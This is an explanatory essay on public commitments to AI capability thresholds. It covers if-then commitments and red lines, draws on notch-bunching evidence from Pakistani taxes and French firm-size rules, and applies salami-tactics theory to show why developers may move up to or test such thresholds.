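# Public commitments on AI capability thresholds: credibility and the incentive to test the line

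## What counts as a firm, public and believed commitment on a capability threshold?

A commitment on an AI capability threshold is a statement, made in advance, that a particular response will follow once an AI system can do a particular thing. The capability might be guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or copying itself to other computers without permission. The response might be a new safeguard, a halt to development or a punishment. Some thresholds use a stand-in that is easier to count, such as the amount of computing power used to train a system. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which came out of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, describes capability thresholds as those that match AI capabilities with safeguards, but adds that no universally accepted definition exists.

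Companies began to publish such commitments in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea that year with the evaluation nonprofit METR, reviewed them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. By then three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) had each published a fairly detailed framework, and sixteen companies had pledged to write one. The sixteen also pledged that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can sign the same one. It requires safeguards soon if the capabilities arrive next year, and little beyond testing if they never arrive.

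### The parts of a commitment

A commitment on a capability threshold has five parts: a threshold, a way of measuring whether a system has reached it, a response, someone who decides whether the response is due, and a party bound by the commitment. Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer has all five. It is an *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them.

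He called the capability that triggers the "then" a tripwire. In his example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his notes, he described the person as likely having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He wrote that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent, but he did not say how much damage counts as catastrophic.

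If a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has them can strip out its safety training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought that in practice this likely means pausing development once warning signs appear.

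The tripwire in this example is hard to measure. The ideal test would give novices the model, some money and basic equipment, and count how often they built the weapon compared with a control group. Nobody can run that test, and the substitutes range from laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins to question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, which were the usual method in 2024. Answering questions is much easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably well below the tripwire, but one that does well could be on either side of it. Karnofsky proposed a safety buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for clear proof. This creates two levels that need to be kept distinct, the one that people think dangerous and the lower one that triggers action.

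Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) added the idea of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in principle. One example is a model guiding an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, the developer has no practical way left to tell whether it has the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should assume the worst is quite possible and act on that assumption. He also sketched six candidate tripwires: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber operations, one on mass persuasion and one on the automation of AI research. To qualify, a threat had to carry a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

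In 2024, the developer mostly decided how to apply its own commitment. Two of the three companies planned to involve their boards or staff in key decisions and to commission outside audits, but the company would still run the tests, interpret the results and choose the remedy. The commitments bound only the companies that adopted them, and the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that early ones could include an escape clause, freeing a company if a rival outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Karnofsky saw these arrangements as a prototype for regulation. Developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

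### Promises and threats

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise about its own conduct. States use the term "red line" for a threat about another party's conduct, in which a government tells that party where the limit is and what will happen if the party crosses it.

Promises and threats create different temptations. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold would profit from going past it, and often does the measuring itself. A state that threatens a rival doesn't want the line crossed, but if it is, the state may prefer to let the matter drop because punishment, such as trade sanctions or sabotage of the rival's project, would hurt the state too. A threat also needs an assurance that a party which stays below the line will be left in peace, since otherwise the target has little reason to comply.

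When a legislature writes an if-then commitment into statute, the developer's promise becomes a threat by the state. The developer may still be tempted to break the commitment, but the state now has the power to respond.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an attempt to get states to do this together. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which began on 22 September 2025, around the UN General Assembly. It started with over 200 prominent signatories, according to the OECD guest post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, and later passed 300. The signatories urge governments to agree internationally on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers want any treaty to be based on a list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can carry out, and an independent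 oversight body. National regulators would license advanced systems and penalise violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across borders.

The campaign only asks for a commitment, and its organisers endorse no particular line. Many of their examples concern conduct, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system or using one for mass surveillance. Others concern capability, such as a ban on developing systems capable of replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation. Of the five parts, the organisers have a fair idea of whom an agreement should bind and who might enforce it, but they leave the threshold and the measurement to negotiators.

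The OECD post also places the burden of proof differently from Karnofsky's scheme. In his scheme, testers look for signs of danger, and developers must adopt the costly safeguards when testers find some. The OECD post would instead require developers to show in advance that a system will not cross the line, and to redesign it if they cannot. For many current language models, according to the post, developers probably could not show this. An uncertain test result could therefore let a model through under Karnofsky's rule but stop it under the OECD post's.

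Governments, too, have so far only made requests. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, endorsed by 22 political leaders, that asks UN members to explore creating an institution to bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement does not define those thresholds, and the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the absentees. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, an earlier article about the Global Call, said Washington and Beijing were unlikely to slow down to enact red lines.

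Diplomacy is older on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example lines. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Three days later, about five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

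### Firm, public and believed

A commitment is firm when it leaves the committed party little to decide once a model reaches the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company frameworks of 2024 differed in firmness. OpenAI committed to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and to keep developing only those that scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind would choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached a warning level too early, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", which left it much to decide. If a commitment is not firm, outsiders cannot identify a breach because they do not know what would count as one.

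Both the threshold and the response have to be firm. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors say a good line should be clearly defined and measurable, address a harm that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, and apply the same way everywhere. They admit that several of their own examples don't fully meet these criteria.

A commitment is fully public when it is common knowledge, meaning that each party knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. An internal policy that no outsider has read gives nobody outside the company anything to rely on, or to complain about when the company drops it. Telling each party separately is not enough either. Suppose a government telephones two rival developers separately and warns each that it will penalise any crossing of a threshold. Both know the rule,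 but neither knows that the other got the call, so each may expect its rival to cross the line and feel pressure to get there first. If the government had made the announcement with both in the room, the rule would have been common knowledge. This matters wherever one party's restraint depends on what it expects of another.

Belief is the hardest of the three to secure. A commitment is credible if the party would want to carry it out when the time came, or would have no choice. Suppose a developer has promised to halt at a tripwire, and its newest model has just reached it. The safeguards are a year off, the training run was very expensive, and a competitor is three months behind. If the developer would now rather ship than halt, and nothing forces it to halt, then anyone who could foresee this situation would have predicted the broken promise when it was first made. The same reasoning applies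 to a state that would be worse off punishing a breach than tolerating it. Karnofsky supported voluntary commitments but did not expect them in the long run to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when there is no penalty for making or breaking it. Cheap talk can still be useful when neither side gains by misleading the other, as when two drivers meet on a narrow lane and agree who will reverse. Commitments on capability thresholds are less informative, because a developer benefits from looking careful whether or not it means to halt. Both kinds of developer will publish the same commitment, and readers can learn something from it only if breaking it carries a penalty.

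Whether a commitment is firm is separate from whether developers believe it. Suppose a developer's payoff equals its capability level, which can reach 130 at most. A state sets a threshold at 100 and threatens a response that would reduce the developer's payoff by 50 if it crosses. A developer that believes the threat stops at the threshold, because stopping there yields 100 and going all the way yields 130 − 50 = 80. A developer that thinks the threat is a bluff expects 130 and keeps going. If the threat was real, that developer ends up with 80, and the state has to carry out a punishment it had hoped never to use. A bluff that developers believe works better, at least until one of them tests it.

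### Testing the line

An actor that faces a firm, public and believed commitment can stay well clear of the threshold or openly cross it. "Testing the line" covers four kinds of behaviour in between. The actor can build up to just short of the threshold and hold there. It can make a series of updates, each too slight to justify the response, that together go well beyond the limit. It can do something at or over the line that it can later blame on accident or on someone else, and watch whether anybody reacts. Or it can dispute the definition or the measurement and argue that what it built does not count.

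AI red lines are easy to dispute. The OECD post says most start with a grey area between behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, which analysis and case studies can narrow. This area is fairly small for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act, but large for "power-seeking", since a system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not qualify. Russell and his co-authors concede in the World Economic Forum piece that even a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

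A developer bound only by its own promise can do all of this too, and it has the advantage of running the tests itself. A score just under the trigger may mean that the model really is weaker, or that the testers did not try very hard to draw out its best performance.

Being close to a threshold is not in itself a sign that a developer is testing it. Capabilities have been rising across the industry, and if-then commitments exist because their drafters think models may well reach the thresholds. A developer just below a threshold may have chosen that position deliberately, or its capabilities may simply have risen that far. The position is deliberate if the developer would be somewhere else without the threshold.

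In the numerical example, the believed penalty makes 130 a worse choice than 100, but it does not reduce the payoff from 100 or 99. This leaves open whether a firm commitment removes the temptation or only moves it to the edge of what is allowed.

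## Why would an actor that believes a threshold will be enforced still move up to it?

An actor that fully believes a threshold will be enforced still has a reason to move up to it, because the penalty applies only to crossing it. In the running example, a developer's payoff equals its capability, up to a maximum of 130, minus 50 if it crosses 100.

A developer at 90 therefore gains ten by moving up to the line at 100. Just past the line the payoff drops to 51, and even at 130 it is only 80. The best choice is therefore exactly 100, and a developer who makes it isn't counting on the threshold going unenforced or hoping to escape notice.

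Developers move up to a threshold they expect to be enforced because more capability is worth more to them, as it would be without the threshold. The threshold only limits how far they go. If it is set at 100, a developer that would have gone to 130 stops at 100, and one that would have stopped at 90 still does.

The penalty also has to be large enough. A penalty of 50 works here because the developer has only 30 to gain by going from 100 to 130. If the ceiling rose to 150, crossing would leave the developer with 100, the same as stopping. At 160 it would leave 110, and a developer that fully believed the threat would still cross. It would also go all the way to 160, since the penalty is 50 however far it goes. A commitment can therefore stop working as the technology improves, even if everyone still believes it.

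### When compliance still does harm

A developer at 100 has complied with the rule. Whether it is safe to be there depends on where the danger begins, how precisely the developer can control its progress, how good the tests are, and what happens to the model afterwards.

The simplest problem is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. If the threshold is 100 but danger begins at 95, a developer at 100 is breaking no rule and is already five points into the dangerous range. The threshold may still have done some good, since the developer would otherwise be at 130, but it also signals that 100 is acceptable.

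Capability may also rise in steps too large to control, in which case some developers that fully believe in the punishment will cross the line unintentionally. Suppose a developer at 92 is considering a training run that will probably take it to 100 but might take it to 108. Staying put is worth 92. If the run overshoots and the response takes away 50 and freezes the developer at 108, the developer ends up with 58, so the run is worth starting only if the chance of overshooting is below about 19 percent. A response that takes away 50 but leaves the developer free to continue deters less. After overshooting, the developer would carry on to 130 and end up with 80, so it would accept any chance of overshooting below 40 percent.

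Measurement introduces a similar error. If tests can understate a model's ability by 10 points, a developer that stops when its model scores 100 has followed the rule, even though the model's actual ability may be 110.

Finally, a model can gain ability after its test when users connect it to tools, developers train it further on a narrow task, or somebody lets it work much longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, notes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training, and that extra computing power during use can change a model's risks dramatically without further training. A score of 100 on the day of the test is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do a year later, unless the testers tried these improvements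 themselves.

### The safety buffer and what it costs

The usual remedy is to set the trigger below the level where danger may begin. If that level is 95 and tests can be off by 10 points in either direction, the trigger should be 85, because a model that scores 85 has a true level of at most 95. Developers who expect the threshold to be enforced will then move up to a score of 85 instead of 100, and their models' true levels will be anywhere from 75 to 95.

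The buffer has to cover the largest likely test error, not just the typical one. If the typical error is 10 points, some models that score 85 will have a true capability above 95, and there will be many of them because developers gather at 85. The buffer also has to cover gains made after testing. If users can add five points to a model after its test, the trigger should drop again, to 80.

Each of these moves makes crossing more tempting, because the developer gives up more by stopping.

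| Capability reached | Payoff with the trigger at 100 | Payoff with the trigger at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 86 | 86 | 36 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 101 | 51 | 51 |
| 130 | 80 | 80 |

A developer that can reach 130 and faces a penalty of 50 for crossing the trigger gets 80 if it crosses. With the trigger at 100, stopping there is better by 20 points, and with the trigger at 85, by five. At 80 the two options are equal, and below 80 the developer does better by crossing. In general, the penalty has to exceed the distance between the trigger and the highest level the developer can reach. If a regulator lowers the trigger to widen the safety buffer but leaves the penalty unchanged, the threshold may no longer deter the developer.

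Better tests would allow a narrower buffer, but testing becomes harder when developers gather near the threshold. Karnofsky pointed out that easy tests are reassuring only while models do badly on them. A firm threshold brings developers to the region where easy tests are no longer informative, and they must choose between a more demanding test and a wide buffer.

### Evidence that people and firms gather at thresholds

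Economists use the term "notch" for a point where one small step brings a sudden jump in cost, and they have measured bunching just short of many notches. AI capability thresholds are notches almost by design, because the commitments worth writing are the ones where crossing is expensive. Karnofsky argued that a risk which developers can remove quickly and cheaply needs no if-then commitment, because they can adopt the safeguard as soon as the risk looks at all plausible.

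The clearest evidence comes from income tax in Pakistan. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses it to develop a method for measuring responses to notches. Each bracket's rate applied to the taxpayer's whole income, whereas most countries would apply it only to the part above the cutoff. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed 12,500 rupees more in tax, and would have to earn at least another 12,500 to make up the loss. Just above every cutoff, there was therefore a range of incomes that nobody should choose, because a person there could work less and take home more. In the running example this range is 100 to 150, which is why a developer with a ceiling of 130 never crosses.

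Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* details the study, which used every personal income tax return filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million in all. For the self-employed, the researchers sorted incomes into bins 500 rupees wide and counted the taxpayers in each. They set aside the bins near a cutoff and fitted a smooth curve to the rest to estimate how many people would have been in each bin without the cutoff. Bunching is the surplus of actual taxpayers over the curve just below the cutoff. It should match the shortfall just above, because the extra taxpayers below the cutoff would otherwise have been above it.

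At the four cutoffs the researchers examined most closely, the surplus of self-employed taxpayers was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number the curve predicted for a single bin. The most responsive taxpayers lowered their incomes by about 10 percent. But many people did not respond at all. Of the self-employed taxpayers the curve predicted in the range that nobody should choose, 51 to 86 percent were still there, as were about 90 percent of wage earners in some ranges.

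Part of the reason was confusion. About 15 to 30 percent of taxpayers in that range got their tax wrong on their returns, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those just below the cutoffs. Fewer people stayed in the range over time. Large AI developers have lawyers and only a few rules of this kind to watch, so inattention should hold them back much less. The difficulty of stopping a training run at a chosen level of capability may hold them back more.

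A surplus below a cutoff might have other causes. Pakistan's cutoffs were round numbers, and many self-employed people report round numbers because they keep poor records. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who did not round, and used round numbers with no cutoff as a comparison. A 2008 tax reform provided a stronger check, because it replaced the notches for wage earners with a schedule in which only the rate on additional income changed. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of the paper, Kleven and Waseem (2012) report that removing a notch eliminated both the surplus below it and the shortfall above it.

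The effect of a safety buffer depends on whether the crowd follows the line when somebody moves it. Another chapter of the Waseem collection describes a case where it did. Pakistani companies paid either 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was more. The two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover. Below that point, a company saved nothing by exaggerating its costs, and companies gathered at 1.43 percent. The surplus there was 4.4 times the expected number in a bin. When the government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, the surplus was almost exactly zero. In 2010 the government introduced a turnover tax at twice the old rate, which moved the switching point to 2.86 percent, and a surplus about half as large as the original appeared there. If a trigger moves from 100 to 85, the crowd should likewise move with it, perhaps with some delay.

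These companies had mostly changed their reports and not their business. The tax had a tiny effect on real production at the switching point, and the researchers calculated that production would have to be implausibly sensitive to tax to explain so much bunching.

French labour law is a closer example to AI regulation, because crossing its threshold mainly brings new duties. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and accept higher costs if it dismisses ten or more of them. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with a main sample of about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms begin to bunch at around 46, and there are fewer than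 expected for some way above 50. The paper estimates that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

Their model also shows which firms cross the line. Each firm compares its profit at 49 employees with its profit at its best size above the line, after paying for the duties. Firms with moderately good managers stay at 49. The most productive firms gain enough from growing to pay for the duties, and they grow past 50. With the researchers' illustrative costs, the smallest firm to cross would jump to 60 employees. If the same holds for AI, the developer most likely to knowingly cross a threshold is the one that could advance furthest beyond it, whose capabilities probably worried the drafters most.

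Researchers dispute how much of the French bunching is real. Garicano and colleagues acknowledged that the drop at 50 is less clear in a second set of records, which employers file about individual workers, although their estimate of the cost held up there. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a significant share of companies deliberately declare fewer workers than they have, and that whether a company carries out the duties depends on the number it declares. They therefore urged caution about estimates that assume full compliance, according to their institute's summary, IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*. If a company can avoid the duties by under-reporting its workforce, the bunching reflects the cost of under-reporting as well as the cost of the duties.

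The method's main limit is that it counts what firms report, so a cluster of reports at 49 workers could come from firms that really have 49 or include many that have 55. It also can't identify which firms stopped at 49 on purpose, because some would have had 49 workers under any law. The estimate depends, too, on the curve, which is a guess about what firm sizes would be without the threshold.

Still, the tax reforms are strong evidence for the basic result. When a threshold is sharp and crossing it would leave actors worse off, a substantial number of them stop just short of it, and they move away once it is removed. The evidence is weaker on how closely AI developers would follow this pattern, because it comes from many taxpayers and firms facing routine enforcement rather than a few rivals in a race.

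### Thresholds set in training compute

The AI laws that most closely resemble these notches base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on capability. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and California's SB 53 at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is over the EU threshold but not California's.

Compute is an attractive trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and stop at a chosen figure. This removes the problem of large, unpredictable steps. It also makes it easy for developers to stop just below the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer can plan a run of 9 × 10^24.

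Compute is only a stand-in for capability, however, and a developer can often get more capability from the same amount of training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules for AI at the point of use, reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model while staying below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of existing models
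- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- using more computing than would normally be optimal when the model answers questions

Every legal threshold that the survey *Beyond Training* compares counts training, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computing that a model uses as it runs. A model can use inference to produce many answers and keep the best, or to reason at greater length before it answers. According to the survey, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. If so, a developer could bring a model from the Californian threshold to well below the European one and lose little capability. The survey offers these figures as a possibility, and the saving surely differs from task to task. Even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold that the survey cites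 applies only to training and leaves enforcement on inference as an open problem.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute. The survey also describes a slower process that weakens thresholds even when no one is trying to avoid them. Training methods improve every year, so a given capability takes less compute to reach, and a fixed threshold corresponds to an increasingly high level of capability. The survey quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

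In the running example, suppose that the law counts training and that 100 is the most capability a developer can train into a model without triggering the response. If longer reasoning adds 15 points that the law doesn't count, the developer can stop at the line and still reach 115. Even after deducting five points for the extra computing, it ends up with 110, compared with 100 if it simply stopped and 80 if it crossed. Unlike a French company that falsely declares 49 workers when it has 55, the developer has told the truth about its compute and obeyed the law.

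It is unclear whether AI developers already bunch below these thresholds. There is no well-known measurement of it, which is weak evidence either way. The Pakistani method would not help much, because it needs enough cases to draw a smooth curve, and few developers train models near 10^25 operations. A few models just under the line could easily be there by chance. Planning documents showing that a developer cut a run short to avoid the duties would be better evidence, as would a change in the size of planned runs after the threshold changed.

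### Is an actor just below the line a problem?

A good reply to much of this is that the rule was meant to produce a developer just below a well-placed line. The state in the example chose 100 because it judged that only capability up to 100 was worth having. Without the threshold, the developer would be at 130. If the state is alarmed to find the developer at 100, it should have chosen a lower number. On this view, bunching is a sign of success, because if no developers gather at a threshold, either none wanted to pass it or none took it seriously.

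This seems right for a threshold that measures what people care about. It is much less convincing for training compute, where a developer below the line may have the capability that worried the drafters. It also depends on whether the drafters set the line expecting every developer to move up to it. Suppose a regulator sees developers at 60, 75 and 90, and sets the line at 100 because it can tolerate one of them reaching that level. As capabilities rise, all three will reach 100. If the danger turns out to begin at 98, all three will be over it at once without having broken a rule.

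A regulator could reduce bunching at the threshold by adding requirements gradually, with a few more safeguards at each level of capability. Kleven and Waseem found little or no bunching among Pakistan's wage earners under the gentler tax schedule that replaced their notches, although companies did bunch at the gentler change in their own tax. This approach suits safeguards that developers can add in stages, but not a halt. Suppose the penalty of 50 in the example were replaced with a penalty of half a point for every point of capability above 70. The developer would then get 85 at a level of 100 and 100 at a level of 130, so it would go on to 130 instead of stopping at 100.

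## How do actors test a threshold without openly crossing it?

The developer in the running example would still rather be at 130 than at 100, and it can get there without a penalty if nobody responds. A response requires someone to decide that a crossing has happened and that punishing it is worth the trouble. An actor can influence both decisions. Most of what scholars know about how actors do this comes from disputes over territory and weapons.

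### Small trespasses and deniable ones

The economist Thomas Schelling joked in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that a child must have invented salami tactics, the practice of doing a forbidden thing in small steps. When his parents tell him to stay out of the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it, so he is not yet "in". Then he stands up, which gets no more of him wet. He wades at the same depth, then slightly deeper, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim too far. No step clearly differs from the one they have just allowed.

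Schelling thought that most commitments leave room for such testing, because nobody can define them in full detail or wants to enforce them over minor violations. A government that has promised to defend its border will not start a war when a few drunken soldiers wander across it. Some trespass therefore goes unpunished, and usually neither side knows exactly how much.

An intruder can test whether a threshold will be defended with an action it can disown. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if it meets resistance, it blames an accident or somebody who acted without authority. The excuse gives the other side a reason not to react and saves the intruder from backing down in public. If nobody objects, the intruder does it again on a larger scale and treats the first occasion as a precedent. An AI developer might do the same by letting a training run go slightly over a compute limit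 and calling the excess an accounting error.

Testing a threshold in small steps can fail. Schelling's example is the Soviet build-up in Cuba, which continued gradually until the United States would tolerate no more. He also noted that a defender known for occasionally overreacting makes every small trespass riskier, since the intruder can't be sure which one will provoke that reaction.

### Taking first and leaving the other side to react

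Salami tactics are repeated faits accomplis. A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will put up with it. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman explains the idea with a robbery. An armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet can shoot him and take it, threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. The third option is the fait accompli, and it doesn't require a convincing threat, though one may help the criminal keep the wallet.

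A developer does something similar if it releases a model first and lets the regulator decide whether to take it away from customers who already rely on it.

States have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by coercive threat since 1918, according to Altman's data as summarized in *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021–22). This ratio counts only successful gains, so it doesn't give the odds that a land grab will succeed. In a presentation, Altman also counted 36 seizures of islands. Only one, the Falklands, led to war, and no outside state fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. But he opened the presentation by citing the two occasions on which nuclear powers had by then fought each other, China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, as reasons to worry about faits accomplis.

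*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, argues that red lines are especially vulnerable if they have any of four weaknesses. A line can be arbitrary, meaning it doesn't fall at a natural break, so a position just beyond it looks much like one just before it. A limit of 10^25 operations is arbitrary because nothing special happens to a model at that point. A line can also be imprecise, as many AI red lines are, which lets the parties disagree about whether a given act crosses it.

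A line is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the outcome it was meant to prevent. For example, a limit on training compute is incomplete if a developer can add capability by letting the model reason for longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found this weakness in US policy on Iran, where the administration singled out uranium enrichment above 90 percent and so gave the impression that it would tolerate work on designing and testing a warhead. Finally, a line is unverifiable if the side that drew it can't reliably tell when somebody has crossed it.

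Altman tested the theory on two crises, using declassified documents. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. Soviet troops did not attack the Western garrisons. To reopen the roads, the Western powers would have had to push through and perhaps shoot first. They flew in supplies instead, which the Soviet Union could stop only by shooting down aircraft. It was unwilling to do that, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949.

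In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union was already sending them in secret and hoped to reveal them once they were in place. The plan depended on the United States being unable to verify what was on the island, and it failed in October when American spy planes photographed the sites. Kennedy also responded without attacking, by announcing a naval "quarantine" that blocked further weapons shipments. The Soviet Union then had to choose between turning its ships back and provoking a clash. It withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey.

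In both crises, each side looked for moves that its opponent could reverse only by using force first. Altman concluded that crises are often more about advancing without attacking than about convincing the other side that one is willing to fight.

He also found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. He argues that such ambiguity makes it easier to take land without a war, so states are more likely to try. Another possibility is that many of these places were worth so little that their owners would have let them go even if the border had been clear.

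In peacetime, states have more often seized territory in a single grab than through salami tactics, a series of small grabs. Cases in which one state repeatedly took land from the same victim are rare, and only about seven since 1918 resemble salami tactics, including Germany in the 1930s and the rival claimants in the Spratly Islands. Repeated grabs may be rare because a second one alerts the victim, or because most states wanted only one piece of land. Small advances in AI capability are harder to see than troops on an island, so salami tactics might be more common in AI than they have been in territorial disputes.

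### When it pays to let a small step go

*Salami Tactics*, by the political scientist Richard Maass, models when such tactics work. In the first of the model's two stages, a challenger decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, which lowers its payoff by c but gains it influence i. The challenger may also expect further gains, xS, afterwards.

In the second stage, the challenger's rival decides whether to accept the result. If it accepts, it loses i and expects to lose a further xR to later steps. If it retaliates, it loses r, inflicts a punishment u on the challenger, and reverses the result with probability v. The rival doesn't know the challenger's plans, so xR may be very different from xS.

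Accepting costs the rival i + xR. Retaliating costs r, plus the same loss if the attempt at reversal fails, which happens with probability 1 − v. The rival therefore does better to accept when

r > v(i + xR)

The right-hand side is the loss that retaliation can be expected to prevent. If retaliating would hurt the rival more than that, the rival should accept the loss, however angry it is.

Suppose the developer in the running example goes from 100 to 130 in six steps of 5, and the state that set the threshold loses a point for each point the developer gains. Responding would lose the state 8 points, but would be certain to undo the latest step and prevent all later ones. If the state considers each step alone, it never responds, because it would give up 8 points to save 5. By the end it has lost 30 points, whereas responding to the first step would have limited its loss to 8.

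A state that looks ahead has to estimate the chance, q, that the developer will go on to take the remaining 25 points. Its expected loss from the first step is then 5 + 25q, which is more than 8 when q is above 12 percent. An early response can therefore be worthwhile even when the state is unsure of the developer's intentions, but the longer it waits, the surer it needs to be.

| Step | Points still to be taken afterwards | Chance of losing them above which it pays to respond |
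|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 12% |
| Second | 20 | 15% |
| Third | 15 | 20% |
| Fourth | 10 | 30% |
| Fifth | 5 | 60% |
| Sixth | 0 | Never pays |

With each step, the state has better evidence that the developer means to continue, but less left to protect. After five steps, even certainty about the developer's intentions is useless to the state.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that one response stops all later steps. If a response undoes only the latest step and the developer can try again, the state gives up 8 to save 5 every time and should never respond. If a response can stop the sequence but works only half the time, the state should act on the first step only if it believes there is at least a 44 percent chance of losing the rest. The calculation leaves out any damage to the state's reputation from backing down, which would be a reason to act earlier.

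A response that did less harm to the state using it would help more than a harsher one. If an equally effective measure did the state 3 units of harm, the state could use that measure at the first step without guessing about the future. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman left the troops in place but stopped the French army's supplies, which it depended on, until it withdrew.

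The developer has its own calculation. If p is the chance that the state lets a step go, Maass finds that the step is worth taking when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xS) > c + (1 − p)u

The left-hand side is what the developer can expect to gain and keep, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to lose. In the example, suppose the step itself involves no loss, and the response imposes a loss of 50 on the developer and sends it back to 100. If the developer wanted only 5 points, it would need to be about 91 percent sure of getting away with the step. It would need to be only about 63 percent sure if success would open the way to all 30, so later gains make a much riskier first step worthwhile.

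In the model, a challenger may also cross while fully expecting punishment, if the punishment is bearable and unlikely to reverse the gain. A penalty of 50 rules this out in the example. With a penalty of 10 and only an even chance of reversal, the challenger could expect to keep 15 points, which is more than the penalty, so it would cross.

Maass uses these conditions to derive five circumstances that favour salami tactics: retaliation would hurt the rival, the gain is hard to reverse, the step is easy to take, the rival has little fear of what comes next, and the challenger expects more to follow. He illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain, whose empire was falling apart and which was in no position to fight a war. In 1810 President Madison sent an agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida, rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed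 the district a month later. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured most of the remaining Spanish forts. The US government told Spain that he had exceeded his orders, then used his conquests to pressure Spain into giving up the territory in 1819. To reassure Spain, the United States accepted a firm border further west, but within six years it was asking Mexico to move that border.

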